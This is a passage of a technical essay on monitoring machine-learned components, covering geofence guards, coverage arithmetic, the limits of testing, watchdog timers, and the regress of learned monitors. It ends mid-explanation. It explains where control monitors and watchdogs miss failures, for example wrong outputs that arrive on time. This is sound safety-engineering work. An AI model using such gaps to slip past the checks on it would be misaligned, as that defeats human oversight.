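# Simple, formally verified watchdogs for machine-learned components

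## What a monitor for a learned component consists of

A learned component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Examples include the object detector in a self-driving car and a language model that decides which command a software agent runs next. Learned components often do their job better than any hand-written program could, but they also produce wrong answers on time and in the right format. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) calls this a silent failure, a confident wrong output with no crash, exception or error code that the rest of the system could react to.

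Many systems that depend on a learned component also have a monitor, a separate part that observes the component or its effects and raises an alarm or intervenes when a stated condition no longer holds. A conventional monitor is ordinary program code or fixed hardware with nothing learned in it. A learned monitor is trained, like the component it watches. Much of this subject depends on whether the final check is conventional or learned.

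### Why reading the weights does not settle the matter

An engineer can read an ordinary program to find out what it will do with a new input, because each line states a condition or a calculation that somebody chose for a reason. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus the arithmetic that combines them with the input. Anyone who has the file can compute the output for any one input, but the file does not provide a general statement about untried inputs, such as "no picture of a pedestrian ever produces the answer 'road clear'". Training adjusted millions or billions of weights together until the outputs on the examples came out right, so no engineer had a reason for choosing any particular weight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the hope is for a network that works on its training examples to work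 on all similar ones, but no strong method guarantees this. They grant that researchers have begun to link learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but judge this well short of the understanding that a safety claim needs.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces the problem to the use of training examples in place of a written description of the component's task. Nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser scan, so the examples always describe the task incompletely, and safety depends on the assumption that the network fills the gaps smoothly. Sometimes the network instead relies on a coincidental pattern in the data. The committee mentions a classifier for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background to identify bears. Test photographs with the same correlation between bears and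 snow would not have exposed the error.

One can prove properties of small networks directly. But the National Academies committee, describing the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, judged that these proof methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use, and thought it infeasible to scale them to foundation models, which are very large and general-purpose. Faster proof tools may narrow that gap, but nobody knows how to write down the property to prove. For example, "there is a car in this image" has no definition in terms of pixels.

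### One decision, followed through the system

Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of an unmanned aircraft flown by a learned controller. The aircraft counts as safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, a "geofence". Something like the following happens many times a minute.

The sensors deliver position, speed and camera images. A perception stage turns these into a local model, a record of what is where at this moment. The learned controller combines the local model with a model of how things move, which may itself be learned, and proposes an action, such as turning east and accelerating. This command goes to the monitor before it can reach the motors. The monitor takes the aircraft's position from a conventional navigation system and calculates where the aircraft would end up if it carried out the command. The calculation does not include whether the action serves the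 mission. If the resulting position is safely inside the fence, the command passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor discards it and a fallback, here a simple guidance program, turns the aircraft back.

The monitor gets the position from its own source. If it used the controller's estimate, one wrong estimate would cause errors in both the controller and the monitor, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

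Unlike some monitors, this one can also stop an action before it happens. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes runtime verification, which observes a run and analyses the record, from runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead. Observation alone may be enough where a person has time to respond to the alarm, but a drone two seconds from the fence needs enforcement.

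### Missed failures, false alarms and coverage

A monitor can miss a failure, doing nothing when the aircraft crosses the fence, or raise a false alarm, turning the aircraft back when it would have stayed inside.

Coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the monitor detects and averts. If the controller would have flown the aircraft out of the fence 200 times in a year and the monitor prevented 190 of those exits, the monitor's coverage is 95 percent. A correct alarm that comes too late to turn the aircraft counts as a miss. If the component fails dangerously at a rate of λ per hour and the monitor has coverage c, the rate of dangerous failures that the monitor doesn't avert is λ(1 − c) per hour.

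Coverage depends on the choice of condition as much as on the quality of the code. Automatic emergency braking in cars is a monitor of sorts. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. A braking program could follow its rule without error and still miss every sideways collision at an intersection. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite an American study that sorts accidents into 37 categories.

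False alarms add up when real failures are rare. Suppose one decision in a million is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous one but wrongly stops one safe decision in ten thousand. It then produces about a hundred false alarms for each real catch, and operators will be tempted to switch it off. False alarms can also affect how the system behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a self-driving car with an oversensitive emergency brake has to avoid safe, sensible manoeuvres that would trigger the brake, so it drives worse than it could. Loosening the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses real failures.

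### Specification and formal verification

A specification states exactly what a program must do. For the geofence monitor, it might read: if the predicted position is less than 50 metres from the boundary, output the fallback command; otherwise, output the proposed command unchanged.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. For the same monitor, it would prove that the code outputs the fallback command whenever the computed distance is below 50 metres, whatever the position, speed and proposed command. Each test checks only one combination of these inputs.

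The proof does not show whether 50 metres is enough in a strong wind. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish validation, which checks whether meeting the requirements would keep the system safe in its surroundings, from verification, which checks whether the specification fits the requirements and the program fits the specification. Only verification can, even in principle, be exact. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its environment, and that this description may not match the world.

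Such a mismatch can be quite ordinary. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), the firm's first analysis amounted to saying that it had validated the code in February and had released only data since then. A geofence monitor also has a configuration file, which holds the coordinates of the fence. If someone mistypes a coordinate, the monitor will enforce the wrong boundary even if its code is perfectly verified.

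### Why testing cannot take the monitor's place

Whether enough testing of a learned component could make a monitor unnecessary depends on how rare failures have to be. Commercial aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure condition be expected during the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. That life comes to between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into a failure rate of roughly one in a billion per hour.

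Testing is too slow to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the best available prediction gives about even odds that it will run for another n hours without failure. The claim therefore needs about a billion hours of testing, which is around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel.

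The even odds come from a short calculation by Littlewood and Strigini. Assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate. Describe what an observer believes about that rate beforehand by a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer who starts with no knowledge, a = 1 and b = 0, so the formula reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, that chance is 99 percent for the next 10 hours, 10 percent for the next 9,000, and about one in a million for the next billion.

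Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the failure record of a command and control system under test. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure; after 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. The remaining faults cause failures so rarely that each takes a long time to find, and fixing it improves reliability only slightly. All of this also assumes that the tests are statistically valid, meaning that they are drawn at random from real operating conditions and that every outcome is judged reliably. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this very demanding even for a target of one failure in a thousand.

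Aircraft software still gets certified, because testing is only part of the evidence. If examining the design makes engineers 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, then, on Bloomfield and Rushby's account, n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more. A new fleet might need confidence in 10⁵ hours of operation for its first year, which takes 10⁴ hours of testing, and each failure-free year of service then supports the prediction for the next. But this approach depends on understanding the design, and engineers don't have that understanding of a learned component. In the formula above, any confidence that the test hours cannot provide has to come from the prior belief, given by a and b, and nobody has good grounds for a strong prior about a large neural network.

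The National Academies illustrate the gap by comparing an image classifier that was right on 97.0 percent of a standard set of photographs with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that is common for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, since one figure measures errors on photographs and the other measures failures of a whole system. But the two error rates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, which is too much for the difference in units to explain.

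Ten thousand hours of testing is feasible and can support a claim of roughly one dangerous failure in ten thousand hours. To reduce that rate to one in a billion hours, a monitor needs a coverage of 99.999 percent. Testing cannot establish that coverage either, because it would require observing well over a hundred thousand dangerous failures. The evidence has to come from understanding how the monitor works, which is possible only for some monitors.

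### Assured and unassured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby, who usually call a monitor a "guard", sort systems by this criterion. A system is assuredly guarded if guards can check and enforce its critical properties without using machine learning to perceive the world or choose an action, and if engineers have assured those guards by traditional methods. The geofenced aircraft is an example. A system is unassuredly guarded if its guards depend on machine learning, as in a self-driving car. A conventional program can handle the physics of braking and steering, but the list of what is on the road comes from learned perception, and a sound check gives no assurance if that list is wrong.

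Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and the tracker never established a path for her. A collision check that relied on that tracker would have had no path to check. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining its sensors particularly poor. Better methods have replaced it, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

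Designers have some choice over which class a system falls into. A driverless shuttle bus needs learned perception if it shares the road, but not if it runs on its own closed track. Designers can also layer monitors, putting a conventional one behind a learned one. If the last monitor is learned, it remains unclear what checks it.

### "Safe use of AI" and "safe AI"

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two opposing views of where the effort should go. In their own view, which they call the dependability perspective, developers trust the learned part as little as possible and base the safety claim on the guards around it. In the other, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance for the learned part itself through training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two, and think most physical systems will have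 to fall somewhere in the middle because of perception.

Bloomfield and Rushby were blunter a year later in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), where they describe a drift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and call it the opposite of what the field needs. They consider the problem of aligning opaque models intractable. They want policy makers to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, above all in high-risk applications, and developers to provide interfaces through which others can attach checks. They concede that this becomes much harder as the AI takes over more of the system. For a language model that writes software or answers letters, it is hard to define a correct result, let alone check for one, and the checker will often need AI as well.

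The case for "safe AI" has plenty of support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out a programme for it in classic engineering order: specify the properties an AI system should have, validate that they are the desirable ones, build the system to meet them, and verify that it does. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), also describes monitoring and intervention as nearly ubiquitous among frontier AI systems, though with varying rigour. Developers are therefore not choosing between the two approaches. They can want a geofence monitor without accepting that alignment is intractable, which a two-page position paper can assert but hardly show. The monitor is justified as long as nobody can demonstrate that the controller fails rarely enough.

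The National Academies committee wants learned components redesigned to hold a verified level of accuracy across all the conditions they will meet, and it also wants systems that survive those components' mistakes. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) summarises a webinar on the committee's report, at which the computer scientist and committee member Thomas Dietterich said that designs must include guardrails that detect a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. One detector the committee recommends raises an alarm when an input resembles nothing in the training data. This detector is itself trained, and the committee says it will never be perfect, because it will not recognise an object as new if the object differs from familiar ones only in a feature that never varied in the training data.

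## Watchdog timers: what they detect and what they miss

A watchdog timer is a much older kind of monitor, with no trained parts. It is a counter, usually in hardware, that resets a computer or puts its machinery into a safe state unless the running program sends a signal in time. Most small control processors come with one, so a system with a learned component will often have a watchdog timer before anyone considers monitoring the component's decisions.

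### From countdown to reset

An engineer sets a period, say 100 milliseconds, and the watchdog timer counts down from it. Each time the program finishes a pass through its main loop, it sends a signal that restarts the countdown. If the signals stop, the timer reaches zero and triggers the processor's reset line. The processor then starts again from its first instruction, and the machine should meanwhile go to a safe state, for example with motors off and valves closed.

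Memfault's *A Guide to Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* lists the common reasons that signals to a watchdog stop: corrupted memory that sends the program into an endless loop, a sensor or memory chip that no longer responds, tasks that wait for each other forever, and an urgent task that uses so much processor time that the others never run.

The spacecraft Clementine shows what can happen without an active watchdog timer. Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, recounts how its processor locked up in May 1994, probably after a software crash, and fired one or more thrusters while it hung. Controllers on Earth sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. By the time a hardware reset closed the valves, the fuel was nearly gone and the craft was spinning at 80 revolutions per minute. The processor had a watchdog timer, but the project had left it unused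 over the objections of the lead software designer. The designers had also set a time limit on thruster firings, but it ran in software and stopped working when the software hung.

*What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) describes two tasks on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft that ran in turn every eighth of a second, each checking that the other had finished. In 1997, one of them needed a lock held by a low-priority weather task, but medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from running and releasing it. The blocked task missed its deadline, and the spacecraft reset its computer. It kept the data it had collected and lost only the rest of that day's activities. The deadline check detected the delay but could not identify its cause, which Reeves's team found by repeating the same activities in a laboratory with detailed logging switched on.

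A timer on the same chip as the program often shares its clock and power supply, so one fault can stop both. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, published in In Compliance Magazine, therefore recommends putting the timer outside the processor, with an independent clock and a supervised power supply. Ganssle adds that the program must have no way to change the timer's settings, because a crashed program may go on executing instructions at random. He once saw the program crash in a gauge that measures hot steel with gamma rays. The watchdog closed the lead shutter, but the crashed code then caused the watchdog to open it again while a vice president had his head in the beam.

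### Signals from code that outlives the task

A restart signal proves only that the code sending it is running. The classic mistake is to send it from a timer interrupt, a short routine that the hardware runs at fixed intervals whatever the main program is doing. The main program can then hang while the signals continue, as Koopman (2010) points out in *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers*. Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog* allows an interrupt to restart an ordinary watchdog only if it first checks flags showing that the various parts of the program have run correctly.

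This mistake came up in a lawsuit over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* presents the findings of Barr, an expert for the plaintiffs who had spent about 18 months with the source code. The engine computer ran 24 tasks, and a timer interrupt restarted its watchdog. Barr listed what happened when each task died. The watchdog reset the computer in one case, and 15 deaths went undetected in at least one vehicle test. In the other eight cases, the engine stalled or another safeguard cut its power, sometimes only after the driver moved a pedal.

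An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) disputes the danger. Its author, who had not seen the source code, argues that a second processor would have detected the death of the critical task about 200 milliseconds after the driver pressed or released the brake, and would have forced the throttle to idle. Barr objects that this safeguard works only after the driver acts, and that a driver already braking when the task died had to release the brake completely to trigger it. The article's argument concerns the car's other safeguards and gives no reason to think that the watchdog would have caught more than Barr found it would.

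*Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014) calls it essential that every task contribute to the restart signal. In Ganssle's design, each task adds one to its own counter whenever it runs. A separate task checks the counters, perhaps once a second, and restarts the hardware timer only if every count lies between a minimum and a maximum. With a one-second check, a task that starts every 50 milliseconds should have a count of about 20. The checking task then sets all the counts to zero, so that the test fails if crashed code jumps into the checking routine. For tasks that run less regularly, Ganssle suggests running the product's full tests for perhaps a day or a week, recording each task's lowest and highest counts, and adding a margin.

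Computers that work together over a network use the same idea, called heartbeats. Each machine regularly sends a short message, and the others treat it as failed if the messages stop. *Panorama* (2018) describes a failure of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, in which clients could not write any data but the lead server kept exchanging heartbeats with the rest. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) attributes most major breakdowns in cloud services to such faults, in which applications are disrupted but the failure detectors report nothing. *Comprehensive and Efficient Runtime Checking in System Software through Watchdogs* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2019) argues that detectors should check the program's internals, since existing ones mostly catch the complete failure of a process. Their follow-up, *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large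 System Software*, examines 100 real partial failures and offers a tool that generates checks from a program's code. These failures all occurred in conventional software, where engineers can at least write down what each part should do.

### Windows, questions and checkpoints

A basic timer accepts a signal any time before it expires. If a processor gets stuck in a short loop that contains the restart instruction, it sends signals continuously and the timer never expires. A windowed watchdog also treats an early signal as a fault. Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* gives this stuck loop as the typical fault that only a window catches. Microchip mentions skipped code and functions that return too soon, both of which make the main loop finish early. A window still misses any fault that leaves the loop time roughly unchanged, such as two steps that run in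 the wrong order.

A question-and-answer watchdog requires the processor to compute an answer, not just send a pulse. In one chip described in Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, the program reads an eight-bit number, computes one new bit from it, shifts the others up by one place and returns the result within the time window. The sequence runs through all 255 non-zero values before it repeats. A program that keeps sending the same reply therefore fails, as does a processor that can no longer do this arithmetic. Texas Instruments' *Watchdog Sequence Events and Status Updates* describes a similar chip that checks the value and timing of each answer and counts failures.

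However, the question is unrelated to the program's real work. The routine that answers it can keep running after another task on the same processor has stopped, unless engineers make the answer depend on that task. In the Texas Instruments chip, the default questions and answers form a fixed table, so a program could look up the replies without computing anything.

Checkpoints make the watchdog signal depend on the program's progress through its work. In AUTOSAR (2024), a standard software architecture for cars, programmers insert calls at important places in the code that report to a supervising program, which compares the reports with a plan drawn up in advance. Alive supervision counts how often a checkpoint reports, to detect a task that runs too rarely or too often. Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints. Logical supervision checks that checkpoints occur in a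 permitted order, which exposes a skipped or misplaced step. After a violation, the supervisor can inform the affected software, stop restarting the hardware watchdog so that it expires, or reset the processor immediately.

Deadline supervision checks the time between two checkpoints only when the task reaches the second, so it detects a step that finishes late but misses one that never finishes. Checkpoints that are far apart reveal little about what happens between them. For example, a task whose only checkpoint is at its start could skip everything after it and still pass the watchdog's checks.

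Analog Devices reports how IEC 61508, a basic international safety standard for electronic control systems, rates watchdogs on their coverage of faults in the sequence in which a program runs. A watchdog with its own clock can be rated low, one with a time window medium, and a combination of timing and order checks high. These ratings don't measure the share of wrong decisions that a watchdog would catch.

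### Choosing the period

The watchdog's timeout period has to be longer than the longest healthy pass through the program. Otherwise the timer produces false alarms that interrupt a working system. Applied EE's *Watchdogs & Recovery* mentions slow sensor communication and erasing flash memory as ordinary delays that can cause a false reset. Its author typically starts with a period of one or two seconds and adjusts from there.

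A long period delays detection. If the program hangs just after a restart signal, the whole period passes before the timer expires. By Barr's account, the Toyota design let an overload disturb the vehicle for 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres. In 60 milliseconds it would travel 1.8 metres. The period plus the time needed to reach a safe state must therefore be shorter than the time a fault takes to become dangerous. Sometimes a period that short doesn't give the program enough time to send its next restart signal, and engineers then have to make the program faster or split it into smaller steps.

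*In Compliance Magazine* describes watchdogs that tolerate a few mistimed signals and reset only when errors accumulate, and others with two time limits, for example 100 milliseconds for restarting the program and 500 for cutting the power. Automatic recovery can hide a fault. Ganssle describes a product whose processor was crashing and resetting up to several thousand times a second. Nothing on the device showed this, and customers complained only of slow responses.

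### Why a wrong answer arrives on time

All these variants check when code runs, in what order, or whether the processor can still do arithmetic. For most neural networks that control a machine, none of this depends on whether the network's output is correct. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs takes 500,000 multiplications whether the camera shows a pedestrian or an empty road, and the processor needs practically the same time in both cases. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the network would run at the same speed but produce nonsense.

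In an example with invented numbers, a windowed watchdog in a self-driving car accepts a restart signal between 10 and 60 milliseconds after the previous one. The steering network always takes 18 milliseconds to produce a command, and the program sends the signal as soon as the command is ready.

| What happens | Time since last signal | Watchdog's response |
|---|---|---|
| The network correctly steers 2 degrees left | 18 ms | Restarts the countdown |
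| The network wrongly steers 15 degrees right, towards a barrier | 18 ms | Restarts the countdown |
| A software error skips the network and repeats the old command | 3 ms | Resets: signal too early |
| Another program overloads the processor | 75 ms | Resets at 60 ms |
| The program crashes | No signal | Resets at 60 ms |

Narrowing the window to between 17 and 19 milliseconds would not catch the wrong command, which arrives in the middle of that window. The program would still reach the checkpoints "image read", "network run" and "command sent" in the right order, and it would answer any arithmetic question correctly.

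Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after an observation, puts this exactly:

P(wrong | on time) = P(wrong) × P(on time | wrong) / P(on time).

When right and wrong answers are equally likely to be on time, the last two terms cancel. If one command in 10,000 is wrong, one on-time command in 10,000 is also wrong, so the timer's signal provides no information about whether a command is right. Suppose a steering system would fail dangerously 100 times a year, five times through a hang and 95 times through a wrong command. A timer that detected every hang and always acted soon enough would have a coverage of 5 percent.

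Ganssle makes the same point about ordinary software, where no watchdog reveals corrupt data unless the corruption disturbs the program's execution. De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, gives the general rule that a fault-tolerant program handles only the faults its designers listed and has no more protection against other faults than any other program. A reset clears a hung program, but it would be a poor remedy for a wrong decision because it reloads the same weights, and the same image will normally lead to the same command. Detecting the wrong command requires checking the command itself or its results, for example with a quality measure.

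### Components that can loop or stall

Some learned components have no fixed running time. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly selects an action, such as a web search or a command, and receives the result, until it signals that the task is finished. The agent can repeat the same failing command indefinitely or wait for a server that never replies. A long running time can therefore indicate a failure, and a timer catches failures that come from the component's own behaviour.

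An agent needs a time limit on each action and a limit on the whole task, set as either total time or number of steps. The action timer detects a server that never replies, but it misses an agent stuck repeating a command, because each command finishes promptly and restarts the timer. The task limit stops such a loop, but it will sometimes also stop an agent that was making slow progress on a hard problem. Neither limit detects an agent that quickly deletes the wrong file.

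Robots have similar open-ended actions. The robot system in *Lessons Learned Developing an Assembly System for WRS 2020 Assembly Challenge* (Naik, Parashar and colleagues, 2021) searched for a hole by moving a part in a spiral. The search ended only when it found a hole and never reported failure, so the team gave it a time limit. Their watchdog also monitored heartbeats from all the robots, grippers and cameras, and restarted any process that failed. The system also used a trained network to estimate where a part lay. That step reported success once it had found at least one object with the right name, so an estimate in the wrong place would have counted as a success, and every heartbeat would still have arrived on time.

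### Timing the monitor itself

A monitor that checks decisions can also crash, and from outside, a crashed monitor may look the same as one with nothing to report. The Toyota software had five fail-safe modes for the throttle. Barr found that all five were in the same task that calculated the throttle command, so they failed when that task stopped.

A watchdog timer works well for detecting a hung monitor. The geofence monitor described earlier can restart the timer each time it finishes checking a command, and only then. If the monitor hangs, the timer, which runs outside the monitor's processor, expires and hands control to the fallback. The fallback must run on hardware that the hang has not affected, because switching off an aircraft's motors in flight is not safe. The timer cannot detect whether the monitor compared the right position with the right boundary, which depends on the monitor's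 code and the data it receives.

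## Why a learned monitor needs a monitor of its own

Engineers cannot write a conventional check for a misread traffic sign, because a sign has no definition in terms of pixels. Instead, they have trained monitors on examples to recognise a component's mistakes. Such a monitor can catch wrong decisions that a watchdog timer misses, but it also makes mistakes. A second learned monitor added to catch those would make mistakes too.

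### The regress in three premises

The argument against ending this chain with a learned monitor runs as follows:

1. Engineers monitor a learned component because they cannot establish its behaviour well enough to rely on it alone.
2. If safety depends on a monitor, engineers must be able to establish the monitor's behaviour better than the component's.
3. A learned monitor has the same defect as the component, because nobody can establish its behaviour well enough either.

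A learned monitor therefore needs a monitor. If that one is also learned, it needs another, and this regress either never ends or ends in something that engineers can justify in a different way.

Conventional software can be simple enough to count as "possibly perfect", meaning that one can give a probability that it will never fail critically. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider possible perfection unlikely for a neural network with a real-world task, because its failures are too easy to find. Bloomfield and Rushby mention small stickers that cause an object classifier to misread a traffic sign. Once someone finds a critical failure, the probability of perfection is zero, and engineers can only estimate how often the component will fail.

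How much evidence engineers need about the monitor depends on the target failure rate. If a component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and one failure in 100,000 hours is acceptable, the monitor needs a coverage of 90 percent, meaning it must catch 90 percent of the dangerous failures. A test can establish that. When engineers test a monitor with coverage c on n dangerous failures, it catches them all with probability cⁿ. If the monitor does catch them all and cⁿ is below 0.05, the engineers can claim a coverage of at least c with 95 percent confidence. Claiming 90 percent requires 29 failures, and claiming 99 percent requires 299. A target of one failure in a billion hours requires 99.999 percent coverage, and claiming that requires about 300,000 failures.

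When the reliability target is modest, a learned monitor can be the last in the chain of monitors, and trust in it then rests on measuring its performance. Bloomfield and Rushby think, for example, that statistical testing could help provide adequate assurance for systems that assess loan applications, which pose no immediate danger to life.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor with a statistical guarantee. It records values inside the network for inputs with known answers, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. If the values for a new input fall into a box of correct decisions, the monitor accepts the network's answer. If they fall into a box of wrong decisions, it rejects the answer. The known examples in a box support a statement of the form

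P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the tolerated error rate and 1 − δ is the confidence. Bensalem and colleagues call this weaker than a guarantee that failures never happen, and they leave the step from single boxes to the whole monitor to future work. They also point out that a monitor could make any network safe by warning about every input, which would make the network useless.

All these calculations fail when conditions change, for example at the first snow of the year if the recorded inputs come from summer.

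A learned monitor might still avoid the component's defect, because judging a decision can be easier than making it. Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley (2018), in *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems*, proposed "watchdog AI" agents for this reason. A watchdog agent only has to keep the system's outputs within acceptable bounds, not find the best action. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the main system of a self-driving car must distinguish pedestrians from bicycles to predict how they will move, whereas a monitor could put a generous safety box around every object, whatever it is. They find it intuitively plausible that the simpler model deserves more trust, but see no credible way to assure it with current methods.

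An easier task should lower the monitor's error rate, but engineers still have to find out how low it is. Checking an answer is also sometimes no easier than producing it. For example, to check the answer "road clear", a monitor has to detect any pedestrian in the image, which is the component's own task.

In the design by Abbass and colleagues, another learned agent, the "shepherd", guided the watchdog agents, and humans oversaw the whole system. The designers wanted each watchdog to be both verifiable and adaptable. They chose if-then rules for the gate through which actions leave the system, partly because people can read such rules and certify them more easily. But they also wanted machine learning to update the rules, and a proof about the old rules does not cover the new ones.

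Some learned monitors may be small enough for a proof. Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that the more scalable proof methods could handle networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while advanced networks had millions. According to Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, networks trained to control vehicles usually have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 neurons each, or at most about 3,000 hidden neurons in total. A monitor of that size whose only inputs are a few numbers, such as distance and speed, can have an exact specification. If engineers prove that the monitor meets it, the chain of monitors can end there, even though the weights came from training.

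This exception is narrow. Hobbs and colleagues still describe such proofs as limited to small state spaces and short time horizons, and impractical for complex spacecraft control. For images, the usual proof shows only that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, so a monitor would pass even if it accepted "road clear" for a picture of a pedestrian and for every slightly altered copy of that picture.

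### Two arguments from 2026

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the regress as a theorem. It builds on Rice's 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever does something unsafe. Suppose such an algorithm existed. To find out whether a harmless program ever stops, we could write a new program that runs the harmless one and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when the harmless one stops, so the algorithm could also be used to decide whether the harmless one stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

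Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's result to programs that rewrite themselves. If the rewriting rule depends only on a program's behaviour, then whether the program stays as safe as it was after the next rewrite is also a property of its behaviour. If the rule also turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then, under a further technical condition, no algorithm can decide in advance which programs will stay as safe as they were.

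The theorem then covers a tower in which each AI system supervises the one below. A supervisor that checks only a limited set of inputs can miss a change, because the system below could behave correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an adequate supervisor must be able to carry out any computation, like the system it supervises, and assumes that it also rewrites itself. The result about rewriting then applies to every supervisor. However tall the tower is, nothing certifies the top supervisor, and every certificate below depends on it.

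These assumptions exclude most monitors in use, because engineers usually freeze a network's weights after training, so the network does not rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could, in principle, certify any fixed finite system, and that it is an empirical question whether a real system ever falls into the gap.

The theorem also concerns certificates about a system's future behaviour. The geofence monitor checks each command as it arrives, so it issues no such certificate. Gumbau Mezquita lists putting a rigid monitor around the system as one way to contain it, though the system loses some of its abilities.

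In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that self-monitoring leads to a regress, as a step towards the paper's main claim that norms cannot govern language models trained on human feedback. A system that checks its own processing for faults relies on that same processing for the diagnosis, so one fault can corrupt both. Checking that the monitor is uncorrupted requires a second monitor, which itself requires a third. Sarma concludes that only a direct interrupt from outside the reasoning process can block the regress, and compares it to a hardware watchdog timer.

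A perception system that checks itself can miss its own errors, as an example from Bloomfield and Rushby illustrates. Some perception systems predict what their sensors will report next and treat a large difference as a warning. If such a system cannot detect white trucks against clouds, its model of the road will omit a white truck ahead, so it will not predict one, and it will not find one in the sensor data either. Its prediction matches its reading of the data, so it gives no warning before the car hits the truck.

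But the argument assumes that the monitor and the component share the faulty capacity. A learned monitor with its own sensors, processor and weights won't necessarily fail when the component does. Putting a monitor outside the component also doesn't remove the need to check the monitor. A watchdog timer is outside the component, but engineers still have to show that the timer works, and it misses every wrong decision that arrives on time.

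Sarma describes an autopilot that receives contradictory instrument readings in a storm and cannot detect that its own processing is compromised, so the human pilot has to override it. A few lines of conventional code could compare the readings and hand control to the pilot when they differ. Although this code makes an inference, which Sarma's interrupt must not do, it can still end the chain of monitors because engineers can check what it does in every case.

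### Undecidable in general, unproved in practice

Rice's theorem also applies to conventional programs, so no algorithm can decide for every C program whether it meets its specification. Engineers can still prove particular C programs correct, because they write those programs with a proof in mind. Undecidability is therefore not a reason to prefer a conventional monitor to a learned one.

For a network with fixed weights and inputs of a fixed size, every question about its outputs is decidable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in one of the experiments below, consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. Searching all of them would find every image for which the monitor accepts a misread sign, but no computer could finish the search, and it would require a list of the correct answers, which nobody has.

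The objection to a learned monitor as the last link is therefore practical, because engineers cannot show that it misses few enough of the component's failures. Unlike the permanent limit set by Rice's theorem, this objection could weaken with better proof methods or a way to specify what an image contains.

### What learned monitors catch

Some learned monitors use the values inside the component's own network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early one. In many networks, an artificial neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so it is off or on for a given image. Neurons near the output tend to represent high-level features. After training, Cheng and colleagues ran the training images through the network again and, for each image it classified correctly, stored the on-off pattern of one late layer in a list for that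 class.

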